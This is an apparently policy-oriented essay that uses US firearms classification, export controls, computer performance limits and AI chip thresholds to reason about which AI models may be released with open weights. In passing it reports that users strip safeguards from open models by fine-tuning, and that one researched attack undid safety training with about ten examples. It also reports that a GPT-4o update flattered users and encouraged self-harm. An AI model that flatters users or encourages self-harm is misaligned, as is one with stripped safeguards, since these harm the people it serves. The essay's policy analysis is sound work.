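# Using arms classification to decide which AI capabilities may be released with open weights

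## Open-weight release and how arms are classified

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so users reach the model only through a website, app or programming interface. Whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most capable models is now politically disputed, mainly because nobody can undo publication and the models have become useful for breaking into computers. In September 2026 Anthropic, a US company that sells access to closed models, argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Both positions appear in an MIT Technology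 Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised.

Firearms law and export controls determine which goods anyone may buy, which an owner must register, which a seller needs a licence to export, and which private individuals may not possess. A government that wanted to restrict only some open-weight releases would face the same kind of classification problem.

### What publication allows and what it ends

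A model's weights are the numbers it uses in the long series of arithmetic operations that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts these numbers over a great many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights as encoding what a model has learned. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or code. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the data and code, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open source" for such releases.

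A hospital that has the file can run the model on its own machines and never send patient records to an outside company. A university can study the model's internals, which a programming interface does not expose. A small firm can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) to handle a language the developer neglected, at far less cost than building a model from scratch. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count all of these as benefits, along with a wider spread of power over the technology. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, produced the framework together.

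The same access lets users remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. A user who runs the model themselves can leave the filters off and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Hundreds of such versions derive from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

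A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer see who uses the model or take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. A website can delete the file, but existing copies survive. Some developers don't use a website at all. NTIA gives the example of Mistral, which released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. Since a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot reverse an open release,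 its control over the model depends almost entirely on the decision it makes before release.

Safety training can be undone in closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this to an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than twenty cents. But OpenAI can watch for such attempts, close the account and fix the service, while nobody can do this for a model that has been downloaded.

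Closed models and search engines carry risks too, so people in the US debate often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and sources already make possible. NTIA adopted this standard, and commenters generally agreed with it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks harmless compared with the one before. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so, as NTIA concedes, the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

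### How a classification regime works

Arms classification matches the legally relevant features of an item to a category, which determines the rules that apply. The maker, owner or exporter usually classifies the item, but a government agency may do so in doubtful cases. The rules may require very little, as with an ordinary over-the-counter sale, or they may require registration or a licence, or impose a ban.

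American firearms law rests on two statutes. The National Firearms Act of 1934 covers a short list of weapons that Congress associated with gangsters, including machine guns, silencers, and shortened rifles and shotguns. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers guns in general and mainly governs who may deal in them and who may have them. A licensed dealer can sell a pump-action shotgun with a 20-inch barrel after a background check, and the buyer registers nothing with the federal government. If the owner shortens the barrel to 17 inches, the shotgun falls under the 1934 Act. The Act's list, as published on govinfo, begins with "a shotgun having a barrel or barrels of less than 18 inches". The federal firearms bureau (ATF) shows pictures of the same shotgun whole and cut down in its guide, *National Firearms Act Definitions*.

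For most of the Act's history, the owner had to apply to the government before making a cut-down gun, pay $200 and enter the gun in a federal register. In 1934, $200 was the average price of a machine gun, according to Gun Digest's *National Firearms Act*. Congress meant the charge to deter people, and ATF's *National Firearms Act*, the bureau's short history of the statute, states that revenue was not the purpose. Congress went further for machine guns in 1986 and banned private possession of any not already lawfully held by 19 May of that year.

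The category and its 18-inch threshold have not changed, but most of the duties attached to them ended in 2026. On 1 January the tax on silencers and shortened guns dropped to zero. On 5 August a federal judge in Texas ruled that key enforcement provisions of the Act are unconstitutional as applied to those weapons. The ruling did not cover machine guns. A separate federal limit on dealers and several states' own restrictions also still stand, according to Lickenbrock's *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (2026), written for the gun-control group Everytown. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to appeal, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*. The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026) records that the bureau stopped enforcing specified registration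 and approval rules nationwide from 9 October.

Export controls apply when an item crosses a border, whoever owns it. Cremean (2026) defines US export controls as restrictions on things that include goods, services, technology, information and money, so a digital file can be controlled just as physical goods can. The State Department licenses exports of military items on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department licenses exports on the Commerce Control List, which covers less sensitive military items and dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Each entry on the Commerce list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). A shotgun used for duck hunting, for example, falls under ECCN 0A502. Whether its exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the barrel length, with 18 inches as one of the dividing lines.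 A fully automatic shotgun falls under the Munitions List instead.

The national lists are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty states agree on common lists that each then writes into its own law. It succeeded COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc.

The US government has already applied export controls to AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the next administration rescinded it that May (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide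 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do this because it controlled the weights. If they had been public, Anthropic could not have stopped people from running their own copies.

### Where a weights file differs from a gun

Unlike a shotgun, a weights file can be copied at almost no cost, and whoever gives it away keeps the original. US controls on encryption software failed in the 1990s, and Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls struggle with anything people can copy and share so cheaply. They expect the same problem with open weights. Running the largest models, however, takes hardware that few people have. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse of the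 largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. Free copying is therefore a strong argument against a rule that tries to stop the file from spreading, but a much weaker one against a rule aimed at the computers that run it.

Registration under the 1934 Act ties one object to one holder, but copies of a weights file are identical and have no serial number or other mark showing who holds them. Once the weights are released, developers cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, according to Tse and colleagues, and users can remove any marking that labels the model's output as machine-made. A government could still keep a register of models, but not of individual copies.

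Officials can measure a barrel's length with a ruler, but to classify a model they must first decide which abilities count, and the tests for those abilities are much less precise. The uses that Özcan and colleagues mention for a model range from customer service to, after some fine-tuning, automated cyberattacks. Export officials are used to items with both a good and a bad use. According to Righetti and Boulanin's *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. But a general-purpose model has an open-ended number of uses. A contributor to Just Security thinks current models can probably generate technical information that US arms and dual-use rules already control, so a user might obtain controlled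 information from a model that nobody classified as controlled.

Users can change a model after release, but this distinguishes models from guns less than people tend to assume. Gun owners can alter a shotgun too, and the 1934 Act expressly covers a weapon made from one. The difference is how far a single alteration can spread. Shortening a barrel produces one short shotgun, whereas a person who removes a model's safeguards can post the result for anybody to download, with no skill required. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

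### Who compares models with arms, and why

People use the arms comparison to support quite different policies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants a federal safety review to cover open models, which it now leaves out, and wants the government to ban those that fail. Critics reply that only law-abiding companies would obey. MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and answers that many governments banned guns anyway and made the public safer. He adds that most people would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a large cloud company to get or run a banned model, and US law can reach both. This is a fair answer within US territory, but for hosts and developers abroad he has to rely on cooperation with China.

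Gomes, by contrast, considers weights more like encryption than like uranium centrifuges, because arrangements like Wassenaar work best on physical, traceable objects. He would therefore build the controls into the chips that run models, under an international body similar to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Lopez Conte (2026), of the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the spread of open models among malicious non-state groups as a proliferation problem, a term used for nuclear and chemical weapons, in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*. A writer in Lawfare, a legal and security journal, compares weights to encryption code and files for 3D-printed guns to work out whether publishing weights is protected speech.

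Another Lawfare contributor objects that the 2026 dispute has become a choice between treating open-weight models as contraband and leaving them to free competition. US officials have talked of sanctions over Chinese models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions. Arms law is seldom so all-or-nothing, since a shotgun can be an ordinary purchase, a registered weapon or a licensed export, depending on its barrel length and destination.

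Grading models in that way would require choosing a threshold and a unit of measurement, since models have no equivalent of barrel length. It would also require deciding who may change the threshold or the consequences of crossing it, as Congress, a judge and an agency each did for short-barreled shotguns within ten months. Someone would also have to decide whether to apply the threshold to the model as the developer publishes it or as a competent outsider could modify it.

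Each developer now answers these questions alone. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more testing, fine-tuned the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

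## Firearm categories set by size, function and features

Congress has separated ordinary guns from restricted ones by their dimensions, by how they fire, and by whether they have certain parts that make them resemble military weapons. It has used the first two criteria since 1934, and gun makers have had plenty of time to respond.

### Barrel length, bore and energy

Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, the National Firearms Act covers shotguns with barrels shorter than 18 inches and rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches. It also covers any weapon under 26 inches long overall that was made from a rifle or shotgun. A gun with a bore (the inside of the barrel) more than half an inch across is a "destructive device", a category that also includes grenades and mines.

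Everyone who applies these limits gets the same answer, which matters a good deal when a mistake is a crime. An owner with a tape measure can find out before cutting down a gun whether the result will be a restricted weapon, and a jury can check the measurement later.

The minimum barrel length for all rifles was lowered to 16 inches in 1960 to exempt sporting rifles that hunters already owned. Until then the limit was 18 inches for shotguns and most rifles, and 16 inches only for rifles of .22 caliber or smaller. The Senate Finance Committee explained in *Tax on Firearms* (1960) that several popular sporting rifles had barrels just under 18 inches, and that it did not believe criminals were likely to use them. Gun collectors and rifle associations had worked out the proposal in meetings with tax officials and law enforcement agencies. An association of police chiefs had asked its members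 whether criminals would use such rifles and had received a divided answer. The Treasury, which then administered the Act, thought the likely effect "not entirely clear" but decided not to object. The committee offered no evidence that a rifle becomes more dangerous below 16 inches.

The same bill introduced the 26-inch limit, which the committee wanted so that officials would no longer have to judge whether a cut-down gun was small enough to hide on a person. Congress kept the concealment test for "any other weapon", a category of gadget guns and other unusual weapons, but the committee proposed cutting the tax on transferring one from $200 to $5. The committee doubted that criminals used these guns much, because criminals could get a pistol or revolver, which the Act did not tax. That reasoning also weakens the case for the barrel limits, since a pistol is easier to hide than a rifle with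 a 15-inch barrel, yet the Act restricts only the rifle.

The half-inch bore limit has the opposite problem of covering too many guns. A common 12-gauge shotgun has a bore of about 0.73 inches, so the limit on its own would classify most hunting shotguns as destructive devices. Congress therefore exempted any shotgun that the government finds "particularly suitable for sporting purposes", which makes a shotgun's classification depend more on an official's opinion than on its bore.

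In May 2020 Canada prohibited firearms with a bore of 20 mm or more, and firearms that can produce more than 10,000 joules of muzzle energy. Energy is a better guide to a rifle's power than bore. Rifles that fire the .50 BMG cartridge, which the US military developed for a heavy machine gun, produce well over 10,000 joules, so Canada prohibits them. US federal law treats them as ordinary rifles because their bore does not exceed half an inch. But an owner cannot measure energy with a ruler, and it varies with the cartridge. Even the 20 mm limit caused a dispute about measurement. Some Canadian hunters feared that it covered their shotguns, and the government had to explain that it measured the bore between the chamber and the choke, the narrowing near the muzzle.

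Manufacturers design guns around such limits. Mossberg sells a 12-gauge pump-action gun called the 590 Shockwave, with a barrel of about 14 inches and an overall length slightly above 26. It looks like an illegally shortened shotgun and fires the same shells. But it leaves the factory with a grip instead of a shoulder stock, and the statute defines a shotgun as a weapon "intended to be fired from the shoulder", so the 18-inch rule does not apply. Because the gun is longer than 26 inches, ATF also does not regard it as concealable. The barrel limits apply only after someone has decided what type of gun it is, and that decision depends on design and intent.

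### Stabilizing braces and weighed factors

The same phrase about the shoulder caused a much larger dispute over pistols. A stabilizing brace attaches to the rear of a large pistol and straps to the shooter's forearm. Many braces also fit comfortably against the shoulder and can serve as a rifle stock. Federal law restricts a rifle with a 10-inch barrel but treats a pistol with the same barrel as an ordinary gun, so the legal status of a braced pistol depends on whether its makers designed and intended it to be fired from the shoulder.

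For close to a decade, ATF held that adding a brace did not change a gun's classification. In June 2021 it proposed using a worksheet to classify guns with braces. Examiners would give a gun points for features such as the size of the brace's rear surface, whether its length was adjustable, and the distance from the trigger to the back of the brace. Four points in either of two parts of the worksheet would make the gun a rifle.

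ATF dropped the worksheet from the final rule, issued in January 2023. Examiners would first ask whether the gun had a rear surface that allowed firing from the shoulder, and then consider its weight and length, its sights, the maker's advertising and how people were likely to use it. ATF assigned no points or weights to these factors. Judge Grasz (2024) of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit wrote that the rule reclassified braced pistols as short-barreled rifles.

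ATF's approach has some merit. A brace that works as a stock gives the shooter a short rifle, whatever the maker calls it, and an examiner who looks at the whole gun will notice this even though measurements alone cannot show it. But two careful owners could weigh the same factors and reach different conclusions, and the one who guessed wrong risked prosecution. Because ATF also considered advertising, two physically identical guns could fall into different categories.

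In 2023 a federal appeals court concluded that ATF had probably broken rulemaking law when it adopted the rule, because the public had commented on a worksheet and then received a quite different test. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas annulled the rule on 13 June 2024. The judge criticized ATF's change of course, saying that an agency that reverses a long-standing policy has to consider the people who relied on it, according to *District Court grants summary judgment in case challenging ATF arm-brace rulemaking* on the law blog John Pierce Esq. The Justice Department dropped its appeal on 17 July 2025, according to Gun Tests' *DOJ Decides not to Continue Appeal of ATF's Pistol-Brace Rule*. ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2026) proposed to delete the criteria from the bureau's regulations.

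It is still uncertain when a braced pistol counts as a short-barreled rifle, because the statutory definition of a rifle still applies. In *Are Pistol Braces Legal Again*, the firearms-compliance vendor FastBound warns that a braced gun can still count as one if it meets that definition for other reasons. In April 2026, Senator Cassidy complained on behalf of a group of lawmakers that ATF was still trying to enforce the theory behind the annulled rule (*Cassidy Letter to ATF on Braced Pistols*, 2026). The classification now matters much less because the 2026 changes to the tax and to registration also apply to short-barreled rifles, but the federal limit on dealers and some states' restrictions remain.

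### Machineguns and the "function of the trigger"

Congress defined a machinegun by its function. The weapon must fire repeatedly "by a single function of the trigger", and it must do so "automatically", with no need to reload by hand between shots. The definition sets no minimum rate of fire and doesn't specify a mechanism. That breadth was useful in 1934, when some automatic weapons fired at the push of a button and others at the pull of a lever, and it has let courts and officials deal with later designs without a new list from Congress. The definition distinguishes the military's M16, which keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger back, from the civilian AR-15, which fires once per pull.

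A bump stock falls near the boundary between semiautomatic rifles and machine guns. It replaces the rear part of a semiautomatic rifle and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. Each shot's recoil pushes the rifle back and the shooter's non-trigger hand presses it forward, so the trigger repeatedly hits a finger that stays still. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, an ordinary person fires an AR-15 at about 60 rounds per minute and a professional sport shooter at up to 180. With a bump stock the rate is 400 to 800, which overlaps with the M16's 700 to 950.

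ATF had told people on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machineguns. In October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used such rifles to fire on a concert crowd, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban devices that make semiautomatic rifles fire faster, but none passed. In 2018 ATF issued a rule declaring bump stocks to be machineguns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, had warned that ATF lacked the authority to impose one and that only legislation would work. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued, as the Supreme Court recounts in its opinion.

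The Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean the physical movement by which the trigger sets off the firing mechanism. In an AR-15, the trigger has to move back to release the hammer and then forward to reset before the next shot. A bump stock makes this cycle repeat faster, but each shot still has its own function of the trigger.

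ATF argued for counting from the shooter's first pull, since the shooter never deliberately pulls the trigger again. Thomas replied that the definition does not distinguish between a finger pulling the trigger and the trigger bumping into a finger. He also found ATF's position inconsistent, because a practiced shooter can bump fire an unmodified rifle by hand, and ATF agreed that such a rifle is not a machinegun.

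Thomas added that the rifle would not fire "automatically" even on ATF's count, because the shooter has to keep the right forward pressure on the gun throughout. He compared it to the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that fires repeatedly if its user holds the trigger down and keeps pumping. ATF accepts that the Ithaca is not automatic, because the user has to work the pump with the other hand.

Sotomayor read the same words as describing what the shooter does. She argued that a trigger's function is to let a person start a firing sequence, and that someone with a bump stock starts one sequence and gets many shots. Her best evidence is from 1934, when the president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress, used "a single pull of the trigger" and "a single function of the trigger" interchangeably. The House and Senate reports on the bill also referred to a single pull.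 In response to the point about the shooter's other hand, she noted that an M16 also needs steady pressure, on the trigger instead of the grip. She added that bump firing by hand takes strength and skill to control the recoil, and that the device replaces both.

The historical evidence seems to support Sotomayor's view of what worried Congress. Even Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock. He thought the text required the majority's result, and that Congress might already have amended it if ATF had kept to its original position. The majority's reading is practical because an engineer can apply it by watching the trigger and counting shots. It also shows designers how to stay within the law, which was Sotomayor's main complaint. She quoted a seller who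 boasted that its stocks were the closest a buyer could legally get to full automatic fire.

Thomas did not consider the law useless just because it could be evaded, since its definition still covers every traditional machinegun. He pointed out that Congress could have used rate of fire but had not. A rate limit would match the danger more closely, but it would be hard to apply because a semiautomatic rifle's rate of fire depends on the shooter. The law would have to specify a standard shooter or, like the failed bills, base the test on whether a device was designed to speed up fire.

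The dispute soon moved to forced reset triggers, which push the trigger forward again after each shot while the shooter keeps pressing. Sotomayor had predicted trouble over these devices, which ATF had classified as machineguns. In May 2025 the Justice Department settled with Rare Breed Triggers, a company that makes them, and agreed not to treat its triggers as machineguns. Meanwhile, ATF issued a rule deleting the bump-stock sentences from its regulations. Bump stocks have gone from legal to banned to legal again, though Congress's definition of a machinegun has barely changed since 1934.

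### The two-feature test of 1994

The 1994 federal ban on "assault weapons" relied on features. For ten years Congress prohibited anyone from making, transferring or possessing 18 named models and variations, and it added a general test for guns it had not named. A semiautomatic rifle that accepted detachable magazines fell under the ban if it had at least two of these:

- a folding or telescoping stock
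- a pistol grip protruding beneath the firing action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash hider, or a threaded barrel made for one
- a grenade launcher

Pistols and shotguns had their own lists. ATF counted 118 models and variations that met the criteria. An appendix exempted several hundred hunting and sporting guns by name, including the Ruger Mini-14 unless it had a folding stock.

Anyone could apply this test by looking at the gun, but manufacturers could also easily design guns that passed it. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), funded by the Justice Department, is the most thorough evaluation. It describes how Intratec responded to the ban. The company made the TEC-9 pistol, the assault weapon that criminals used most often, and brought out the AB-10, short for "after ban". The new gun lacked the threaded barrel and barrel shroud but was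 otherwise identical, and it still took the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines. Colt sold a version of the AR-15 without the flash hider, threaded barrel and bayonet lug, but kept the pistol grip because the law allowed one feature. Congress had partly anticipated such changes. An early draft of the bill covered "substantial substitutes" for the named guns, but legislators removed those words to win votes.

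Both sides of the gun debate think the list fails to single out the right guns, but they draw opposite conclusions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, opponents of the ban call the features largely cosmetic and object to the whole idea. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, argued in *A Further Examination of Data Contained in the Study On Target* that the industry had achieved "almost absolute success" in evading the ban and that Congress should strengthen it.

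"Almost absolute" fits the rifles much better than the pistols. Koper and colleagues found that production of AR-15-type rifles fell by 51 percent between 1993–94 and 1996–97, after a rush to build them before the ban. It then rose by 156 percent by 1999–2000, and manufacturers made more of the legal versions in 1999 than of the originals in 1994. Over the same two periods, production of assault pistols and their legal replacements fell by 80 percent and then by another 35 percent, and Intratec went out of business. Demand for all handguns was falling as crime fell, so the ban does not explain the whole drop, but the decline was steeper for these pistols than for others. Koper and colleagues infer that the redesigned guns satisfied rifle buyers but not pistol buyers.

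Before the ban, assault weapons accounted for about 2 percent of gun crimes in most studies and no more than 8 percent in any. Afterwards, their share fell by 17 to 72 percent across all six cities the researchers examined. The decline was mainly in the use of assault pistols. The researchers saw no clear fall in crimes with assault rifles, partly because the legal substitutes were so similar and partly because these crimes were rare to begin with.

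The same statute also limited new magazines to ten rounds, whatever gun they fitted, a better-aimed rule that received less attention. Koper and colleagues consider a large magazine arguably the most important working part of most assault weapons, and guns with large magazines made up 14 to 26 percent of crime guns before the ban. Yet in the four cities where the researchers could check, the use of large-magazine guns other than assault weapons held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s. They attribute this to the exemption for magazines already made, of which Americans had about 25 million. Importers brought in another 4.7 million between 1995 and 2000. A ten-round limit could matter in perhaps a small share of attacks. In a study of handgun attacks in one city, 3 percent of shooting incidents involved more than ten shots, and they accounted for almost 5 percent of the victims.

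Koper and colleagues could not credit the ban with any of the decade's fall in gun violence, and expected the effects of renewing it to be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". They also thought it was too early for a final verdict, because the stock of pre-ban magazines would take years to run down. The ban expired on 13 September 2004.

Import officials had meanwhile corrected their own test. Since 1989 they had refused foreign semiautomatic rifles with any one of several listed military features. In 1998 they also began refusing rifles that could accept a large magazine made for a military rifle, which excluded 58 more models. Many of these had no pistol grip, flash hider or bayonet mount, so they would have passed a test based only on outward features.

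### Lines for AI models

Like a limit on a gun's length, a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would be easy to apply. Developers could work out before training whether a model would exceed it. Some would then build to just within the limit, as Mossberg did by making its gun slightly longer than 26 inches. Others, whose popular models were just over the limit, would ask the government to change it, as rifle owners did in 1960. The Finance Committee could easily grant that request because nobody had recorded what danger the 18-inch figure was supposed to reflect. If drafters record the reason for a number, later officials can judge such requests against that reason.

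A functional rule would track the danger more closely, but it would have to be worded more carefully than Congress's language about the trigger. Suppose a law restricted open-weight models that can "autonomously" break into a computer network. Models often do such work inside a separate program that gives them the results of each step and prompts them for the next, and a person may have to approve some of the steps. One lawyer would count only the instruction that started the job and call the model autonomous, while another would count every approval as a new human act and conclude, much as Thomas did about the shooter's other hand, that the model had done nothing autonomously. The drafter can settle this by stating in the text whose actions count and working through a few borderline cases.

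Lists of features would probably become ineffective soonest. If a rule applied to models that come with built-in tools for running code, a developer could publish the same weights without the tools and leave users to add them. Covering "substantial substitutes" as well would close that gap, but an official would then have to judge how similar two models are. A regulator that prefers to weigh several factors can learn from the brace rule to publish the test it will actually use for comment, and to say how much each factor counts before penalizing anyone for misapplying the test.

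## Performance thresholds for computers, chips and AI training

The US government has long used performance figures to decide which computers need an export licence. It extended this method to AI chips in 2022 and to AI models in January 2025. Officials were worried about uses such as nuclear weapons design, which a specification sheet doesn't show, so they limited speed or the amount of arithmetic instead. Unlike the 18-inch gun-barrel limit set in 1934, these limits become outdated as computing gets cheaper. A limit that covers a few rare machines when officials write it may cover office equipment ten years later.

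### Supercomputers and the MTOPS limit

In the 1990s exporters rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated from the machine's design rather than measuring its speed on a real task. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while sales to Iran or Libya were practically impossible. Most of the argument was about a middle group that included China, Russia and India. The table gives the general limits of 1992 and 1994, followed by the limits for civilian buyers in that group.

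| Date of rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in the same countries faced lower performance limits until 2000. *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counted seven revisions to the export thresholds since 1993, which raised them nearly a thousandfold.

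Without these increases, the Commerce Department would have ended up licensing office PCs, since new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. The limit rose according to what the government could still hope to control, which had little to do with what was dangerous. Computers of a given speed remained as useful to weapons designers after shops started selling them. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the much-cited example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, which engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

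Congress tried to make presidents consider the danger as well by requiring, in its defence authorization law for 1998, a report before each increase in the threshold. The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers abroad, their possible military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO examined the report behind the January 2002 increase and found that it concentrated on availability and overstated it. The administration had chosen 190,000 MTOPS because new servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would run at about that speed, and industry representatives had told Defense Department officials that such servers would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the report named as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing one. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign availability because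 industry had made its case informally.

The United States made that increase without the agreement of the other Wassenaar countries. They revised their common list in December 2002, and a year later the United States stopped requiring licences for computers below 190,000 MTOPS, except those going to embargoed or sanctioned destinations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The bureau runs the Commerce Department's dual-use export controls.

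Buyers could get around any limit on single machines by linking several into a cluster. In December 2000 the limit for China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that clusters of uncontrolled computers had already reached about 70,000. Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have helped for long, because a buyer could add more machines.

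Officials disagreed about how well a cluster could substitute for a single large computer. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that clustering had made effective control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis from the previous October had concluded that a cluster could not match a single large machine. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without the manufacturer's software people had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs by hand. Clusters do well on work that divides into independent pieces and poorly on work whose parts constantly exchange results, and the MTOPS figure did not distinguish between these kinds of work.

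MTOPS lasted until 2006 partly because nobody had agreed on a better number. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, its supporters valued a common standard for all types of computer and thought an imperfect benchmark was better than none. Experts had proposed counting processors instead, or adding memory and connection speeds to the formula. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), all the alternatives either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

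The bureau's main complaint about MTOPS was that it ranked computers wrongly. The formula counted low-precision arithmetic, which cheap processors had come to do quickly for video and sound, and so overstated their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It also understated the performance of vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and that mattered most for national security.

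The replacement measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision operations, in trillions per second. The exporter multiplies that speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. Officials based these weights on how the two kinds performed on realistic work. The new limit was 0.75, so a computer needed a licence above roughly 0.83 trillion operations per second if it used vector processors, or above 2.5 trillion if it used other processors. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

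This was a better way to compare machines, but the limit became outdated, just as MTOPS limits had. In December 2021, the Wassenaar countries decided to raise it from 29 to 70 because the next generation of large commercial servers would probably exceed the old limit. The United States adopted the change in its own rules in early 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that the Wassenaar countries expected the new limit to last only a few years.

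Some limits became outdated because nobody updated them. In 2006 an anti-terrorism control still started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985. Officials kept that limit and only converted it to the new unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security also admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" another old figure while raising the main limit. That figure was in a provision on processing times.

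### AI chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the fastest AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both thresholds. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later turned the faster H100 into the H800 in much the same way.

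A year later, the government dropped connection speed from the test. It kept the processing score, now called total processing performance, and added a measure called performance density. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule was too complex, and the Bureau of Industry and Security promised simpler calculations in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can do 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by the length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting speed in a different number format. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

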